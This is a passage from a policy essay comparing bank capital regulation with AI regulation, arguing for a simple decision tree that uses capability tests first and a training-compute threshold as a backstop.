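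Bank research offers a partial solution to having too few failures to study. *Forecasting Bank Leverage* forecasts banks' leverage ratios because researchers cannot estimate a standard model of bank failure in years when hardly any banks fail. An AI regulator could similarly test how well training compute predicts success on a simulated company network or in a trial with biology graduates. That would measure the link between compute and ability, but not the link between ability and harm. For banks, the link between leverage and failure is close to arithmetic, because a bank with a leverage ratio of 4% is insolvent once it loses more than 4% of its assets. But whether a capable AI model causes a catastrophe depends on who uses it, what safeguards it has, and how well the target is defended.

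**The link between compute and ability also changes quickly.** A leverage ratio of 4% absorbs the same share of losses in any decade, but the compute needed for a given ability may be falling threefold a year. This is probably an even bigger problem for refined models. In the simulation, the IRB model needed about 20 years of defaults to meet its target, while AI test results from even three years ago come from a very different technology. A regulator using a ten-factor score would have to update ten weights from the little evidence that is still relevant, instead of a single threshold. Rapid change is therefore a reason to prefer a simple rule, provided the regulator revises it often.

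**A developer's assessment also relies less on past data than a bank's model does.** A bank uses the records of other borrowers to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. A capability test observes the AI model itself, so a clear success shows that the model has the capability, even without a statistical record. The argument against complexity therefore applies to elaborate scoring formulas but has little force against testing.

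Aikman and colleagues describe a decision tree for heart patients that works in this way. If the patient's electrocardiogram shows one particular sign, the doctor sends the patient to intensive care without weighing anything else. Only if the sign is absent does the doctor ask about chest pain and then about a short list of other symptoms. A regulator could assign AI models by a similar tree:

1. Has a competent evaluator shown that the model has a dangerous ability? If so, the strict safeguards apply.
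2. If not, was its training compute above the threshold? If it was, the strict safeguards apply until the regulator accepts evidence that some of them are unnecessary.
3. If it was not, only the basic duties apply.

The tree needs no weights, and it can use a decisive test result as soon as one exists. Its weak point is the last step, where an untested dangerous model gets only basic duties. Adding a second simple trigger, such as the developer's annual spending, would catch some of these models. The bank results suggest that this might also let the regulator set each threshold less strictly without missing more models.

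**Goodhart's law applies to compute as well**, because developers have a reason to stay just below a threshold. A regulator could also collect measures that carry no duties, such as a developer's computing capacity for running its models. Developers would have less reason to distort these measures, so the regulator could use them to detect when the compute threshold was becoming a less useful guide.

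### Backstop or main rule

Haldane and Madouros could argue for making the leverage ratio the main rule because it had predicted which large banks would fail. Without a comparable test of whether compute predicts harm, the argument for simplicity does not justify making compute the main measure of a finished model's danger. Before training, regulators still have to rely mainly on a compute threshold, because there is no model to test.

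Once tests exist, the argument supports using compute as a backstop. Developers would have to keep a short list of safeguards, such as security for the weights, on any model above the threshold, even if its assessment was favorable. If the list covered nearly everything, compute would again be the main rule, like a leverage ratio set too high, and developers would have little reason to produce better evidence.
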